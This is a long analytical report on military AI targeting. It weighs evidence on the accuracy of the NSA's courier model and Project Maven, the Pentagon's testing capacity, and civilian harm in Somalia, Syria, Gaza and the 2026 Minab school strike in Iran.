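The 99,000 phones did not represent deaths, or even entries on a strike list. SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?* answers its own question with "probably not". One critic it cites considered the random forest a good method but thought there was too little training data, that the data was unrepresentative, and that the validation was inadequate. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* notes that it is not publicly known whether the agency later refined or discarded the system. The slides are good evidence of how the NSA measured success in 2012, but much weaker evidence of how it chose anyone to kill.

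### Where ground truth comes from

For extra training data, the NSA searched the intelligence reports in its own files for the word "courier", collected the mobile numbers in them and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. The software then learned to look for phones that travelled in similar ways, so to some extent it must have learned which journeys analysts already found suspicious.

The agency also ran the software on all 55 million phones. Six of the 100 highest-ranked phones were already under surveillance, which the NSA calculated was 46 times the number expected by chance. This is decent evidence that the software agreed with the analysts, but it doesn't show whether the analysts were right about those six phones or who owned the other 94.

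According to Nextgov, the system apparently flagged Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who often travelled to conflict areas for his work. A reporter who meets militants may have travel patterns much like their courier's. If the analysts who prepare the training data already suspect such a person, the software's developers will count the flag as a success.

The labels that developers call ground truth may be wrong, as with the "ISIS pickup truck", and this can distort a score. Suppose the people who labelled a set of test images got 10% of them wrong. Software that identified every object correctly would agree with only 90% of the labels, while software that copied all the labellers' mistakes would score 100%.

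Project Maven had trouble with labels from the start. Katrina Manson told The Wire China that the team first relied on volunteers from the armed services, whose work was inconsistent. Some volunteers got so fed up that they wrote expletives on the images. The team then tried several companies, with mixed results. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone, and Manson says problems remain.

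Some objects are easy to label reliably. In a 2020 exercise at Fort Liberty in North Carolina, an AI program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). After soldiers confirmed the choice, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The tank label could be checked by inspecting the object, but looking at a man on a motorcycle doesn't show whether he is a courier, and a missile that kills him may also destroy the evidence of whether he was one.

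### How accurate is Maven?

The best-known comparison of Maven with people became public in 2024. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* reports that in these tests the software correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps.

The analysts were clearly better at that task, but software can look at far more images. If 1,000 tanks were spread evenly over a region, analysts with time for a tenth of the images would find about 84 tanks, while software that scanned every image would find 600. Manson heard a similar argument from Maven's developers, who said the two were not directly comparable. They wanted algorithms to search areas too large for any human and people to check the results. They also found it hard to tell whether algorithms were better or worse than humans, because they had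 no baseline for human performance.

The 60% figure leaves out false alarms, and the usefulness of such a search depends on them. *The Economist*'s review of Manson's book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), reports that long after Maven was deployed in Ukraine, it produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, if the imaginary region covered 10,000 square kilometres, the 600 correct detections would come with 100,000 wrong ones, and only 0.6% of all detections would be correct. This is not an estimate of Maven's performance, because real operators could narrow the search or filter the results, for instance by ignoring everything except tanks. But it shows why anyone citing the 60% figure should also give the number of false alarms.

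Other published figures also come from Manson's reporting. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of the book, covers the early use of Maven in Somalia.

| Where | What Manson reports | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Somalia, early use | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Afghanistan | 70% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
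| Ukraine, before retraining | 10% to 30% | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, long after deployment | Ten wrong detections per square kilometre | *Point, click, destroy* |

The rows of the table measure different things, so they can't be read as a record of progress or decline. The Somalia figure concerns the share of flags that are correct. The percentages for the other countries are probably closer to the share of objects found, though neither account defines them. The number of wrong detections per square kilometre can't be turned into a percentage without knowing how many real objects were there.

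An accuracy figure also depends on whether each frame or each group of frames counts as one test. Manson told Tech Policy Press that early versions of Maven examined each still frame of a video separately, so a box would appear in one frame and vanish in the next. Suppose software finds a truck in 60% of frames and raises a false alarm in 5%. If its errors in different frames were independent, then over five frames it would spot the truck at least once 99% of the time and raise at least one false alarm 23% of the time. Errors in neighbouring frames are not independent, because a shadow that causes an error in one frame will probably cause one in the next. Still, the developers could truthfully report 60% or a much higher figure for the same software.

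Maven also clearly helped in some cases. *Point, click, destroy* describes a shepherd who walked into view just before an American drone strike. The analyst took 40 seconds to notice him, but Maven detected him in less than a second when the team later ran it on the same video. This result is encouraging because the software was looking for a person, regardless of which side the person was on, which may not be apparent from the percentages. A mistaken flag also does far less damage if it makes a crew stop and look again than if it proposes a target.

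All these figures are for object-recognition algorithms. The Maven Smart System also uses old databases, language models and its operators' judgement, so an object-recognition score doesn't measure how often the whole system produces a lawful target. CSIS writes that the platform can speed up decisions without losing analytical rigour, but it supports this with figures for speed and staffing, not accuracy. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of how the army and its contractors developed the platform, treats the platform's operational details as inappropriate to publish.

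### When the terrain, the weather or the enemy changes

Maven's algorithms depended partly on the background, like the neural network that relied on snow to recognise wolves. They had worked in Afghanistan, where people stood out against dusty yellow ground, but could hardly recognise anything in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle.

In Ukraine, Maven's algorithms performed poorly in snow. They also couldn't distinguish intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off, which made them useless for assessing whether a strike had worked. The Maven team collected satellite images of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv and had its contractors retrain the algorithms. Detection scores began to recover, but this took time. An army that relies on AI for speed in the first days of a war may be using its algorithms when they are least reliable.

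Retraining also needs data that the military may not have kept. *Point, click, destroy* reports that training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images. When the team wanted to find submarines, it learned that the navy wiped the hard drives on its patrol aircraft after every mission.

Since 2023, the United States has collected a huge number of images of Chinese ships. Officials have shown General Caine an algorithm that recognises a Chinese destroyer. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy is still lower than anyone would want. On a small drone boat with only one camera, a drop of sea spray can interrupt ship tracking.

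People in the US military told her that they would accept more risk at sea, where a miss hits water, than in a city, where it hits civilians. This makes sense for weapon accuracy but is less reassuring about identification, because a drone boat that mistakes a ferry for a warship would be aiming at civilians.

Enemies can also change their behavior to avoid detection. If couriers learn that swapping SIM cards attracts attention, they can stop, and the software will then flag fewer couriers but just as many innocent people who swap SIM cards. An accuracy figure based on last year's data would not reveal this. Testers would have to identify some current couriers by other means and check whether the software had missed them.

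### Collateral damage estimates

Planners use another kind of number to judge how many civilians an attack may kill. In *Probabilities towards death*, John Emery discusses American software that drew the area a bomb would damage. It was nicknamed "Bugsplat", supposedly because the irregular patch on the screen looked like a squashed insect.

In simplified form, a collateral damage estimate adds up the expected deaths in each place the weapon could affect:

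expected civilian deaths = *n*₁*d*₁ + *n*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *n* is the number of civilians in a place and *d* is each civilian's chance of being killed in the attack. Engineers can estimate *d* from weapon tests and from what they know about buildings. Estimates of *n* usually have to come from surveillance or from assumptions about how many people live there and when they are at home.

Suppose planners expect five civilians in the target house, each with an 80% chance of dying, and ten next door, each with a 20% chance. The estimate is 4 + 2 = 6 deaths. If the target house instead holds 40 people who fled from another district, the estimate should be 32 + 2 = 34. The software could model the blast perfectly in both cases. A drone might not reveal the difference, because people hiding from air strikes tend to stay indoors.

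The estimate also depends on planners having identified the target correctly. When they mistake a clinic for a command post, as in the earlier example, they may count its patients and nurses as enemy staff. The expected number of civilian deaths could then be close to zero, which would make the attack look especially careful. A better blast model would not correct this, because planners misidentified the building before they ran the model.

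The same average can also describe very different risks. An estimate of one death could mean that one person will almost certainly die, or that there is a 1 in 40 chance of killing 40 people at a wedding. Commanders need to know which it is to judge whether the harm would be excessive.

These estimates are still worth making because they can lead planners to use a smaller bomb, change the direction of attack or wait until night. Even a rough blast model can help compare those options. But to learn how well the estimates predict deaths, a military has to compare them with the number of people its strikes killed. Azmat Khan's review of American air strikes suggests that the Pentagon often lacked the information to do so.

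### Verification and validation

Parnas's distinction between meeting a specification and having the right one is close to what engineers call verification and validation. The software in the worked example would meet a contract specification to find 90% of the people in a category with no more than 5% false alarms. Validating the software would mean establishing whether those rates hold in the town where the army plans to use it, whether reviewers can cope with 67,000 flags, and how many of the flagged people are lawful targets.

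Testers need a very large test to show that an error rate is very low. If software raises no false alarms in *n* independent trials, they can be 95% confident that its true false alarm rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 trials with no false alarms. They might have to repeat the test for snow, jungle and each new version of the software.

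The Pentagon's main independent tester is the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) accepts that testing every combat scenario live is not feasible. The office wants to use simulations more, but only if testers keep comparing the simulated results with physical tests. It also wants to measure how operators cope with a system, including their workload, fatigue and frustration, and says surveys are often the only way to do this. A survey may reveal that officers feel rushed, but it can't show how many wrong targets they approved. To count those, testers would need something like the exercise with planted errors.

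Language models make testing harder still. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the Pentagon's older AI systems did one task and stayed the same after testing, whereas generative models do many tasks and change constantly, so a single test before deployment is no longer enough. They cite a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Newer models may do much better, and general-knowledge questions are a poor guide to errors in Maven, but the wide range is a good reason to test each military task separately.

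The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the armed forces to adopt leading models within 30 days of release. It also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing requirements that are not set by law. Kane and Chaudhry support removing many of the old barriers, but they are concerned that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. In May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities. Kane and Chaudhry add that hasty testing may not speed up adoption, because operators avoid systems they don't trust.

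### The Pentagon's test office after the 2025 cuts

Congress created the test office in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had failed in tests or in combat. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its civilian staff and drop any work that was redundant or not required by law. In his memorandum, he predicted that this would save more than $300 million a year.

The civilian posts listed in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, total 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. A letter from members of the armed services committees, released by Senator Warren's office (2026), cites the same audit but gives 126 posts before the cuts. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) also reports a loss of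 nearly 100. On either count, about two-thirds or more of the posts disappeared within weeks, and only some had been restored by January.

The number of weapons programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, and the office described the changes in its annual report as a way to concentrate on its legal duties and avoid duplicate work. But the remaining officers told GAO that they had more programmes to assess, sometimes in unfamiliar fields, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. They also had trouble getting test data for about two months because work had stopped on a support contract.

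Fast-moving programmes may escape the test office's oversight entirely. The Pentagon's "middle tier" of acquisition is a fast track for prototypes and quick fielding. According to the lawmakers' letter, only 15 of its roughly 110 projects were on the oversight list in February 2026. Some of the test office's staff worried that the armed services could use this route to avoid realistic tests. Congress has since required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job, and the lawmakers argue that the Pentagon is not complying.

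The office's report for 2025 has no entry for Maven among its department-wide or Army programmes, perhaps because Maven was not yet a program of record. According to the letter, the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July 2026, so outsiders will find it harder to check whether later reports include Maven.

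## Has algorithmic targeting reduced harm to civilians?

Many supporters of algorithmic targeting promise that fewer civilians will die once an army starts using the software. Tests that measure how often the software recognises a truck can't show whether this is true. The public record from Somalia, Syria and Gaza does not support the promise, but it is too limited to prove the opposite.

### The claim that AI saves civilians

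In 2024 Christopher Maier, the assistant defense secretary responsible for special operations, told reporters that his forces were starting to look at how AI could make war safer for civilians. According to Defense One's *Special operators hope AI can reduce civilian deaths in combat* (2024), part of the reason was that civilian harm would be much harder to prevent in a large war, such as one with China. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* also identifies many ways AI might help.

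Palantir makes a stronger claim about Maven, a system already in use. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by The Intercept and Airwars, quotes a spokesperson who called Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war".

In August 2021, during the withdrawal from Kabul, an American drone strike killed ten civilians. Kraus quotes a member of the Maven team who wrote on LinkedIn that the victims "would have been alive" if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. Software might have shown the crew a child near the car. But the Americans had followed the driver, an aid worker, for hours and mistaken him for a bomber, and an algorithm that labels cars and people would not have corrected that mistake.

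A Google engineer who opposed the company's work on Maven complained that people always say AI will save lives without saying how. Kraus thinks this is easy to answer, because AI can quickly spot civilians whom people miss. But he says the net effect on civilian deaths is unclear, since more efficient targeting could also lead commanders to order more strikes. Protecting civilians does not seem to have been a priority for Maven's founders. A review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven in the Australian magazine Inside Story concludes that they mainly wanted to save soldiers.

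Figures from Somalia make it possible to look separately at the number of strikes and the number of civilian deaths per strike.

### Somalia before and after Maven

US forces had carried out raids and drone strikes in Somalia for more than a decade, mostly against the armed group al-Shabaab, before Maven's algorithms arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Manson told Tech Policy Press that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there "wouldn't ruffle so many feathers". In *Maven's dawn* (2026), the version of the investigation on Airwars' website, Shabibi quotes Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, as calling Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

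Shabibi used Airwars' records of alleged US strikes to compare the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. The last row of the table is derived from the first two.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times as many |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times as many |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | About 1.4 times as high |
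| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times as high |

Most of the threefold rise in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If the average strike had killed as many civilians as before, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

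The increase in harm per strike could be due to chance. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153). With numbers this small, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 17.

The comparison therefore doesn't show that Maven made individual strikes more dangerous, though it is evidence against a visible benefit to Somali civilians. Shabibi finds no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but he also writes that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

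### What else changed in Somalia

Besides Maven, the biggest change was that Obama's rules for protecting civilians were loosened in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived. Strikes in parts of Somalia no longer required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Donald Bolduc, the retired general who led US special operations in Africa at the time, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically". Shabibi adds that lower-ranking officers gained the power to approve strikes and that the military relied more on private contractors.

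Looser rules could explain both the extra strikes and the extra deaths per strike, even if the software had no effect. The dates make the comparison harder still, because the "before" period includes about 15 months under the old rules and nine under the new ones. Comparing April to December 2017 with 2018 and 2019 would be more informative, but that short a period contains few strikes, and the war was also changing.

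It is also unclear how much US forces used Maven at first. According to Kraus, the special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. They returned to it later with help from a Maven contractor, and during a live raid an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom no analyst had noticed. Some strikes in the "after" period may therefore have happened while the software was disconnected, and outsiders cannot tell how many.

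New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* (2024) warns that Airwars' totals are less useful for comparing periods because they combine strikes that the United States has declared with others that local sources allege. Airwars includes both because it wants to find cases that deserve an investigation. Its total rose from 20 strikes in 2022 to 47 in 2023, for example, but declared strikes rose only from 13 to 15, and Turkish or Somali forces may have carried out many of the others.

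The problem was probably smaller in 2018, when fewer countries were flying armed drones over Somalia. Still, Shabibi reports at least 104 civilian deaths across his two periods, whereas Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 for all declared or likely US actions since 2007. His figures probably include some deaths with weaker evidence of US responsibility.

Official counts are a poor substitute. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told The Intercept (2019) that US Africa Command did not appear to investigate on the ground. None of the 150 people Amnesty had interviewed had spoken to an American or Somali official about the attacks. According to Airwars (2018), the command denied for a year that a strike near El Burr on 1 April 2018 had killed any civilians. The Intercept (2023) found that the strike had killed a woman and her child, whom the Americans had mistaken for one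 man. The strike took place four months after Maven reached Somalia, but the public record does not show whether the crew used the software.

Somalia is becoming even harder to study. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) takes its strike count from Africa Command, but the command stopped sharing its casualty estimates in 2025.

### The van at Barisha

On 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the hideout of the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Barakat Ahmad Barakat, a farm labourer, was on his way home in a van with two friends. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander then called in an attack. It killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off Barakat's right hand.

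The Pentagon rejected Barakat's claim that the men were civilians. Its 2020 review concluded that they had shown hostile intent by ignoring warning shots. NPR sued to obtain the review and described it in *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023). American troops had watched the van drive 165 metres along the road towards them without trying to stop it. An aircraft then fired across the road, 15 to 20 metres ahead of the van. Even at 15 miles an hour, the driver had only two or three seconds to react in the dark.

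The rest of the case against the men was weak. A pilot thought a second explosion meant there were weapons in the van, but the reviewers could not establish what had exploded. The military dropped an early report of shooting from the van. An analyst recommended a top-secret annex with any intelligence on who the men were, but US Central Command later found no record that anyone had written it.

The reviewers also treated the lack of metadata in photographs of the van as evidence against the claim. Metadata in an original image file records when and where the photo was taken. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*, by a member of Airwars' staff, points out that most social media companies remove it automatically. After NPR's investigation, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

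If Manson's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road at Barisha that people had not noticed. Larry Lewis, a CNA researcher who has advised the US government on civilian casualties, told NPR that the troops' mistake was misidentifying civilians as a threat. Better detection can give soldiers more people to suspect. It could also have given these troops more time to stop the van safely, if they had used it that way. We can't tell whether, without Maven, they would have noticed the van a few seconds later and attacked it anyway.

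### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel has used algorithmic targeting in Gaza on a much larger scale, but most of what the public knows about it comes from anonymous officers. A program called the Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender proposes people. The Gospel worked so fast that officers compared it to a "mass assassination factory", according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

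The journalist Yuval Abraham revealed Lavender in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, after interviewing six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and at one stage had marked 37,000 as suspected members. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human".

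Abraham also reported that the army checked a sample of several hundred names and accepted an error rate of about 10%. The errors were people with a loose connection to an armed group, or none. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 such people were on it, though the army did not attack everyone listed. The rate also measured only errors about membership, which does not settle whether someone is a lawful target. In the first weeks of the war, the officers said, the army allowed strikes that it expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. For some senior commanders, it allowed more than 100.

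If the reported limits on civilian deaths per strike are right, they probably mattered more to civilians than the error rate. Suppose an army bombs 100 homes to kill 100 junior militants, but ten of the targets are civilians misidentified as militants, and each strike also kills 15 civilian bystanders. In total, 1,510 civilians die. Perfect identification would prevent ten of the strikes and save 160 civilians. With the same errors, a limit of five bystander deaths per strike would save at least 1,000.

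A strike can kill many civilians even when software has helped find the intended target. In April 2025 the New York Times reported that Israeli intelligence had used an AI tool for analysing phone calls to help locate Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, in October 2023. The resulting strike killed Biari and, by Airwars' count, more than 125 civilians.

The Israeli military disputes much of Abraham's account. In 2024 it said it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and that it does not carry out strikes if the expected civilian harm is excessive. Israel has not published the review records that could settle part of this dispute.

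In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli intelligence database. As of that May, it listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so named fighters made up about 17% of the total. The military said the figures were incorrect. Some of the other dead may also have been fighters whom the database did not name. The percentage covers the whole war and does not separate strikes that relied on software from those that did not.

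In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military unit. The Guardian had reported that the unit stored huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on the company's servers, and that officers had used such calls to research targets. In March 2026 Airwars noted that Israel had never officially acknowledged killing civilians in an AI-assisted strike.

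Commanders chose the limits on civilian deaths, and another army could use similar software with much stricter ones. But a permissive limit does far more damage when an army has thousands of targets ready, and software probably made it possible to have so many. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment argues in the podcast episode *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026) that AI gave Israel more targets than its military could responsibly process. An army cannot use the resulting rush as an excuse. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an attacker who deliberately shortens the time for checks must still take the precautions the law requires.

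### What a sound study would need

Researchers cannot measure AI's effect on civilian harm without knowing which strikes used it, and the US military says it cannot always tell. In February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find them. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing near a parked car, and the military later sent his family a letter of condolence.

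Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson first replied that there was no indication of AI at any point in the targeting process, then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 that Moore had described.

This is hard to reconcile with an argument that Manson has heard in Maven's favour. She told Tech Policy Press that the system could improve accountability because it tags every piece of data, so investigators can trace it. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency also created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products. The Pentagon could keep that label in the file for each strike, but it would also have to record what the software did, because confirming the location of a known base is very different from drawing attention to a stranger's van.

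The strikes with and without the software also have to be comparable. If officers use Maven mostly for hurried attacks on moving vehicles, those attacks may kill more civilians than other strikes whatever the software does. The Pentagon could reduce this problem by giving new software to units in random order while all of them follow the same rules.

Suppose the software cut the share of strikes that harm civilians from one in five to one in seven. The trial would need about 680 strikes with the software and 680 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. At the pace of strikes in Somalia in the two years after Maven arrived there, that would take almost 18 years, but the 2026 campaign against Iran included more than enough strikes.

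Researchers should not rely on average deaths per strike alone, because a few disasters can dominate the average. The United States has acknowledged killing more than 140 civilians in two strikes in Yemen in 2025, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). That is more than the minimum civilian death toll for all 217 strikes in the Somalia comparison.

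Average civilian deaths per strike can also fall without making anyone safer. If 100 strikes kill 40 civilians, and another 100 strikes on empty depots found by software kill none, the average drops from 0.4 to 0.2, but the same number of civilians have died. Supporters could argue that the extra strikes save lives by shortening the war, an effect that a study of individual strikes would miss. To test that, researchers would have to compare whole campaigns, which differ in many other ways.

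Someone other than the attacker also has to count the dead. The Pentagon's report on Yemen followed Airwars' strike-by-strike documentation. Congress required the Pentagon to create its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, but according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the second Trump administration has sought to close it. The Pentagon's records list no civilian deaths from the attack at Barisha. Independent investigators would need to establish who the victims were as well as how many died.

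## How did a school in Minab become a target?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The public evidence suggests that the missiles landed where American officers had aimed them, but that the officers had aimed at the wrong building. The school building had once belonged to a naval base, and a US target database apparently still listed it as military.

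It is less clear why nobody corrected the entry, or whether the Maven Smart System contributed to the mistake. The Pentagon has investigated but had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Most of what the public knows about decisions inside the military therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

### From naval base to school

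The school shared a block with buildings of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) Navy, a major target of the American campaign. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. Nearby watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* dates the wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. By 2017 a play area was visible on Google Earth.

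Public information was enough to find the school. A Reuters investigation, published in the Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, found years of material about it online. Reuters also found the school in Iranian business listings.

The Post reported that the school may have kept some link to the IRGC Navy, but experts told the paper that a school is not a legitimate target just because it is beside or even inside a military compound. On 10 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth alleged that Iran was firing missiles from schools. When the Post asked for evidence, his office referred it back to those remarks. Human Rights Watch (2026) wrote two days later that nobody had presented evidence of a military objective on the school grounds.

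### The analyst's note

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of thousands of potential targets. Each has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the Minab entry was probably the responsibility of either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff.

At least one analyst flagged changes to the building in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* investigation. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the information never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but no one updated its entry.

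The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes. Its planned replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. By 2020, the Government Accountability Office had pointed out long-standing problems with the system.

Judging by the analyst's note, someone in American intelligence recognised in 2019 that the building no longer matched its military label. The military therefore had the information it needed to correct the entry, but it held the correction in a separate system and planned the attack using the old label. Better image recognition would have helped little unless its results reached the target database.

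"Outdated data" is also a weaker explanation than it seems. The Decoder cites a report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The school had its own entrances at least three years before that, so an analyst who looked closely at a clear image from 2019 should have seen good reasons to doubt the military label. Perhaps nobody looked closely, or whoever did trusted the label more than the image.

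The DIA's priorities may have contributed. According to the Times, the agency had long focused on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea, and Iran's navy was not a top priority. When President Trump made the navy a major target of the war, planners needed entries that the agency had had less reason to maintain.

### From the target list to the strike

People briefed on the preliminary investigation told the Times that the DIA's "target coding" still labelled the school as military when it reached Central Command, and that officers there used the outdated data to create the strike's coordinates.

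The Post's sources were less sure what the military thought the building was. One said the military had identified it as a factory and approved it as a target. Another knew of an arms depot on the target list in the same area, but did not know whether officials had mistaken the school for it. The first account implies that the target list entry for the school building was wrong. If the second is right, the depot's entry may have been correct, and someone may have matched it to the wrong building. The preliminary findings fit the first account better, but an out-of-date entry does not by itself explain why anyone called the building a factory.

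The military should have had several opportunities to catch the mistake. In Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military leaders describe the compound as a "deliberate" target, one that planners choose in advance. Military lawyers review the list of such targets, and analysts normally recheck each one in the last 24 to 48 hours before an attack. If they notice anything odd, they can request a software comparison of old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone requested one for the Minab compound.

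US doctrine also makes target vetting, a check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, optional. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, according to The Decoder, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting. Three people familiar with the process told the Post that older targets may not have been rechecked because of the campaign's speed and scale.

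A legal review would not necessarily have helped. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* points out that a military lawyer who relied on the DIA's label would have started from the same error. Approval by a senior commander has the same weakness. A three-star officer usually gives it, but the public does not know who approved this target.

### The morning of the attack

American and Israeli strikes began across Iran at 9.45 a.m. local time, according to US officials cited in Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). The provincial governor said missiles hit the school an hour later. But Abdollah Karyanipak, whose two young sons were pupils there, told the Post that he reached the school at about 11.20, after a call asking parents to collect their children. He said he was waiting outside when the first missile struck. A local media organisation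 with ties to the government was present at the interview.

Accounts also differ on the number of missiles and the time between them. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two missiles hit the school a short time apart. The first hit the lower floor, and the second killed many children who had moved upstairs. Just Security describes three missiles and says that after the first, the principal moved pupils to a prayer room and began calling parents. Karyanipak remembered two more blasts within five or ten seconds of the first.

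The interval between the missiles determines whether anyone could have stopped the later ones. Nobody could have reviewed the target again in ten seconds. If several minutes passed, investigators would need to know whether the later missiles were already in flight and whether anyone was watching the site.

### An accurate missile and a wrong target

President Trump at first blamed Iran, telling reporters on 7 March that the Iranians had "no accuracy whatsoever" with their munitions. But an accurate missile will also hit a school if someone aims it there. From images and fragments, weapons specialists identified the missile as a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have.

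The UN mission published its report in September 2026. The Human Rights Council created the mission in 2022 to investigate Iran's crackdown on protesters, and the report also accuses the Iranian government of crimes against humanity. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) quotes the report's central finding on the strike, that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact". The mission ruled out both a stray missile and damage from an attack on the base next door. It counted seven points of detonation across the school and the base, with direct hits on the centre of the school.

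The mission also found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks. It considered the school clearly identifiable, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, summarises the finding by saying that the United States "intentionally targeted a school building". The building was the aim point, but readers could take the phrase to mean that American officers knew children were inside. The mission worked from interviews, satellite images, videos, munitions analysis and official Iranian statements. Investigators can use such evidence to establish where a missile was aimed, but can learn little from it about what the officers who aimed it believed. The finding fits well with the American officials' account of a mistaken label, since planners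 who trusted the label would have aimed at the middle of the building.

### How many people died

Published counts of the dead range from at least 156 to at least 175, the figure Iranian officials gave in the first weeks of the war. UN Geneva's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement* gives a reported total of 168. Airwars (2026) used dozens of sources to identify the victims by name, and reconstructed family trees to link siblings to each other and to parents who also died.

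| Source | Deaths | Who is included |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials, in The New York Times | At least 175 | Mostly children |
| Volker Türk, in UN Geneva | 168 reported | Pupils, teachers, school staff and their loved ones |
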